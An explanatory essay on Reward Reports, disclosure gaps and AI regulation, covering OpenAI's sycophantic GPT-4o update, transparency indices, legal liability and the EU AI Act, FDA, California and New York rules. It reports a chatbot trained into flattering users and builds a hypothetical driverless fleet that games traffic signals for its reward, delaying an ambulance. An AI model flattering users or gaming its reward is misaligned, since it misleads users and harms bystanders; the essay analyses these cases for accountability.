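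The specification could not show that the training rewarded flattery. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that outsiders don't know how much effort a company puts into making its models follow such a document. A company that works hard to make its model follow a mediocre specification may end up with a very different model from one that puts little effort into following an excellent one. He also notes that little public research existed as of mid-2026 on how developers train a chatbot's personality, and argues that people need this research to know whether companies are changing their models to increase engagement. A Reward Report would describe the intended behavior and the reward in the same document, so readers could look for conflicts between them.

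System cards are documents that developers publish alongside major new models. OpenAI described its own in 2025 as accounts of safety testing for big launches. The sycophantic update was a smaller release, one of a series of changes to a model already in use. OpenAI had not proactively announced it, and admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Documents that a company writes for launches can leave out what it changes between them, which is the same gap that the traffic example showed in model cards.

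Companies score poorly on voluntary disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each covering a specific piece of information. The 13 companies in the third edition averaged 40 out of 100, compared with 58 the year before, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing power.

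Part of the drop comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. It also made some existing indicators stricter and included Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, so the lower average doesn't prove that the same companies became 18 points less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that some companies did publish less, and gives Meta's fall from 60 to 31 as an example. Meta had helped outsiders document BlenderBot 3 three years earlier. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, because there are no strong incentives across the industry.

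Even a company that disclosed its whole reward function might not be able to explain what its model had learned. The GPT-4o update combined the new use of votes with other changes, including some that involved memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually, and the trouble may have come from combining them. A changelog that listed each change separately could have been accurate without revealing the problem.

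OpenAI's researchers had far better access to the rewards and training data than any reader of a Reward Report would have, yet a week after the release they could offer only a tentative account of what caused the model's flattery. They had seen ChatGPT's memory feature make it worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company recognized the problem only after two days of monitoring how people used the new version. A complete entry under reward details could have led a reader to suspect the problem, but only observing the model could confirm it. The template has a field for unexpected behavior after deployment, but someone has to discover the behavior before recording it.

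## Legal accountability, from the 2022 argument to the rules of 2026

OpenAI decided for itself how much to reveal about the GPT-4o update. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues argued that Reward Reports should become part of outside oversight, so that third parties could audit a company's design choices and challenge them in court. They matched each of the three kinds of feedback with a branch of American law.

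The 2022 argument links control feedback to antitrust, the law against the abuse of market power. The example is a self-driving car company that moves from managing its own cars to managing traffic across a whole city. American courts judge many business practices under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits. If the company's Reward Report listed the designs it had rejected, a regulator could ask whether a different reward would have served passengers equally well without shutting out rivals. Once the fleet covered a large enough area, the regulator could also treat the company as a common carrier, which must offer everyone fair and equal access.

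The pairing of control feedback with market power is the weakest of the three. Even a thermostat has control feedback, so having it doesn't imply market power. A company is more likely to dominate a market through behavior feedback, because it alone can retrain on its users' data.

Exogenous feedback corresponds to administrative law, which governs how public agencies make and justify decisions. Suppose a state buys an RL system that recommends when to close businesses during a pandemic. Officials don't know what technical choices shaped the advice, and the vendor lacks the officials' expertise. A Reward Report would record which choices each side made.

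The white paper also discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that courts apply constitutional limits to some privately built systems. A court would ask whether the vendor performs a function that traditionally belongs only to government, whether the state compelled or strongly encouraged the vendor's actions, and whether the two are closely entangled. This could work for a controller that Caltrans operates, but it would do little for Los Gatos, where private apps redirected public traffic without a contract with the town.

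### A fleet that games the traffic lights

Gilbert and colleagues paired behavior feedback with liability. Under strict liability, as they describe it, a producer is responsible for the harm its system causes even if the producer didn't intend any. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the producer acted irresponsibly toward a harm it could have foreseen and prevented. Learned behavior makes negligence hard to prove because designers can argue that nobody chose the behavior or could have predicted it.

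The white paper describes a hypothetical driverless fleet that learns to game the traffic signals of a residential neighborhood, to the detriment of other road users. It discusses who is at fault but gives few details, so the details that follow are invented. Suppose the signals give priority to a side street when several cars are waiting there, and the fleet's reward depends only on its own passengers' trip times. The cars learn to arrive at side streets in groups, which keeps the main road at red. In June an ambulance gets stuck on the main road and reaches a patient too late, and the family sues.

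| Report | Main entry | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| January, before launch | The designers considered a penalty for delaying other drivers but left it out for lack of data. They warn that the cars might learn to exploit the signals. | Fleet managers and the city |
| April | Trips are faster than the simulation predicted. Engineers find that the cars are grouping at side streets. | Fleet managers, who do not pass it on |
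| July | The company adds the penalty to the reward. | Fleet managers and the city |

The January report makes it hard for the designers to argue that they couldn't have foreseen the behavior. It also shows that city planners approved the fleet despite a warning. The April report is most damaging to the managers, who knew what was happening from then on and hid it. If the ambulance had been delayed in March, the managers would have had a better defense, and the dispute would have been mainly about whether the designers and the city should have accepted the risk.

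Without the January warning, the family would have to show that a reasonable designer would have foreseen the problem. The April report could not prove that, because it shows only what the engineers learned after launch. Under strict liability, foresight would matter less, but the April report would still help prove that the fleet caused the delay.

The same records can protect a careful company. If the designers had compared several rewards and chosen the safest, the report would be evidence of reasonable care. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to document how the alternatives compare on risk, and to make choices that would not count as negligent.

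Lawsuits are only one of the uses they had in mind. They named three policy audiences:

- trade regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which could use the reports to structure investigations
- standards bodies and agencies responsible for a particular sector, such as the Department of Transportation
- civil society groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, which may notice harms that appear far from the system that caused them

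The long-term aim was to certify systems by domain. A traffic system, for example, would have to meet standards for traffic, with a Reward Report as part of the procedure, and its designers would need public credentials, much as civil engineers do.

### The incentive to write little

The fleet's designers would have been safer in court if they had not written the January warning. A company that expects its "design receipts" to become evidence against it therefore has a reason to keep them vague. This objection is inferred from companies' incentives, and nobody has tested it on Reward Reports, since no developer is known to have published one about its own system.

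Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence removes part of the problem. It generally stops plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, so companies have less reason to fear making one. The rule would probably cover the new penalty in July, but not the January warning or the April discovery, the entries that matter most to the family.

The objection is also weaker because plaintiffs can already demand internal emails and test results. The engineers who discovered the grouping in April would probably have discussed it in writing anyway, so a Reward Report would mainly make the evidence easier to find.

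Lawmakers could make the reports mandatory, so that leaving a field blank would itself break the law. But a company could still fill the field with a vague sentence such as "the cars may interact with signals in unexpected ways". Companies might write more frankly if they filed the reports confidentially with a regulator, but then the family and civil society groups could not read them. Outside auditors could compare the entries with the company's logs if they had access to the logs and the skill to interpret them.

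### A critique from one of the authors

In March 2023, Gilbert returned to the subject with Soham Mehta and Anderson Rogers to look at what happened when governments made documentation compulsory. Their main precedent is the environmental impact statement, which a 1970 law requires American agencies to write for major projects. These statements often ended up justifying projects. The one real strength of the process was that agencies had to respond to every public comment, even those outside their own goals, which opened up decisions they had previously made in private.

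The volume of comments then grew greatly. The comments and replies in a 1977 statement on an oil storage site in Texas took up 15 pages, while one project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. Agencies rarely have the staff to deal with that many, and a popular chatbot could attract far more.

Canada's algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire for government systems. Mehta and colleagues examined one completed for a tool that reads employee reviews. It included yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, with no room to elaborate. It also covered the general type of data the tool used and whether staff had a documented process for handling unexpected effects. None of the answers would help anyone trace a harm to a design choice.

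China requires companies to file short written answers about their algorithms, including their risks. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studied the partly public filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site. They found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the contents. This is some evidence that requiring companies to file does not make them candid, although the regulator may have received more information than the public did.

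Reward Reports fail to track key metrics over time, so Mehta and colleagues propose combining standard benchmarks with user complaints. They follow the example of HELM, a test suite that runs different language models through the same scenarios and scores them on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Developers would sort complaints into the same categories and use the results in each new version of the report.

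This would make versions easier to compare, but the seven headings would miss some of the most important complaints. Diesel noise in Emeryville fits under none of them, and a chatbot's flattery fits only under a very broad reading of "accuracy". The system would need a category for other complaints and someone to read them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a Reward Report by law. Its *Annex IV* lists what providers of "high-risk" systems must put in their technical files, including "what the system is designed to optimise for". The file must also cover the key design choices and the assumptions behind them, the suitability of the performance metrics, foreseeable unintended outcomes, planned changes, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. The phrase about optimization was already in the Commission's 2021 draft, so it can't have come from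 the white paper.

In their 2023 paper, Gilbert and colleagues criticized governance proposals, including the draft Act, for often assuming that systems are static and that people document them only afterward. That criticism doesn't fit the final law well. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 11, the documentation must exist before a system goes on the market, and the provider should keep it up to date.

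The phrase about optimization is vague enough that the fleet's provider could answer "efficient and safe transport" instead of giving the actual reward function. The annex also requires "the relevance of the different parameters", which could mean the weight of each term in the reward, but a provider might interpret it as something less revealing. Unlike a Reward Report's changelog, the annex does not explicitly require the provider to explain why it made each later change.

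Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the file available to national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market, but the public does not see it. The file is a confidential version of a design receipt, and it helps an injured person only if an authority acts or a court orders disclosure.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals directly with behavior feedback. It requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This would apply to a hiring tool that learned from its own past recommendations. It is a design requirement, though the technical file has to show how the provider meets it. The requirement doesn't cover feedback that is harmful but unbiased, or changes in the outside world that never return to the system as data.

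*Article 72* of the Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release. They must collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life, under a plan included in the technical file. The purpose is to check that the system still complies with the Act, which is a narrower question than how the system has changed its surroundings.

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including the technical file and Article 15. These requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavy compliance burden to late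 technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

The postponement covers only part of the Act, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and that part does not include Article 72. But the monitoring Article 72 requires is supposed to check compliance with the postponed requirements, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are also postponed. The monitoring duty will therefore probably have little effect before December 2027.

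High-risk systems already in use when the requirements begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Giving the traffic controller new weights every six weeks might not count as a significant change, but lengthening its planning horizon probably would. Systems intended for public authorities, such as Caltrans's controller if it were in Europe, must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

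The controller would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components for managing road traffic. In 2026 the European Union narrowed that category to exclude systems that only improve performance or service, but kept those whose failure would endanger people. The driverless fleet would mostly be exempt, because road vehicles come under separate product laws and only a few articles of the Act apply to them. A film recommender like MovieLens fits none of the listed areas.

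Separate documentation rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers to record what the model "is designed to optimise for", the reasons for key design choices, the training data, and the computing power and energy used. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm must also include their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing and fine-tuning.

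According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must maintain this documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. Companies that build products on a model also receive information about it, but providers only have to publish a summary of the training content. If OpenAI added thumbs votes to a model's reward today, the AI Office could ask about it, but ChatGPT's users would have no right to the answer under these rules.

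The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office more power to check what companies write about systems built on their own general-purpose models and systems on very large online platforms. It can inspect offices, question staff, appoint outside auditors and order companies to preserve records. Companies that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information face fines. These powers answer part of the candor objection, because an inspector could find the April report even if the company had left it out of the file.

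### Medical devices, California and New York

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead reviews changes in advance. Under a law from December 2022, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan for updates it expects to make. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each.

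For example, the maker of a heart-rhythm detector could plan to retrain it on recordings from more hospitals, and to release a new version only if it missed no more cases than the old one. Significant changes outside the plan generally need a new review. This requirement gives the FDA the power to stop a change, which a changelog does not. The plan focuses on whether the device stays safe and effective, so it could miss a wider effect, such as doctors losing practice at reading the recordings themselves. Only a summary of the full plan that the FDA sees is made public, if anything is.

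California and New York require publication, but of different information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish its intended uses, any restrictions, and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets.

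New York's RAISE Act requires similar safety frameworks from January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the risks from a chatbot that flatters its users would rarely qualify. The law also requires developers to justify changes to their safety policies, but a developer could change a model's reward without changing its policy, and so without having to justify the change.

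| Rule | Reward Report fields covered, at least in part | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Goal, reward details, failure modes, evaluation, changelog | Oversight metrics, reasons for later changes, people outside the intended use |
| EU, general-purpose models | Goal, reward details, data flow, computation footprint | Oversight metrics, stakeholders, changelog |
| FDA change control plans | Retraining, evaluation, performance standards | Oversight metrics, rejected rewards, effects beyond the device |
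| SB 53 and RAISE Act | System details, evaluation of catastrophic risks | Reward details, feedback, changelog for the model |

None of these rules explicitly requires oversight metrics, the Reward Report field most likely to have exposed the lack of a test for flattery in GPT-4o. The EU could add this field for high-risk systems through the guidance and template for the monitoring plan, which the Commission must publish by September 2, 2027.
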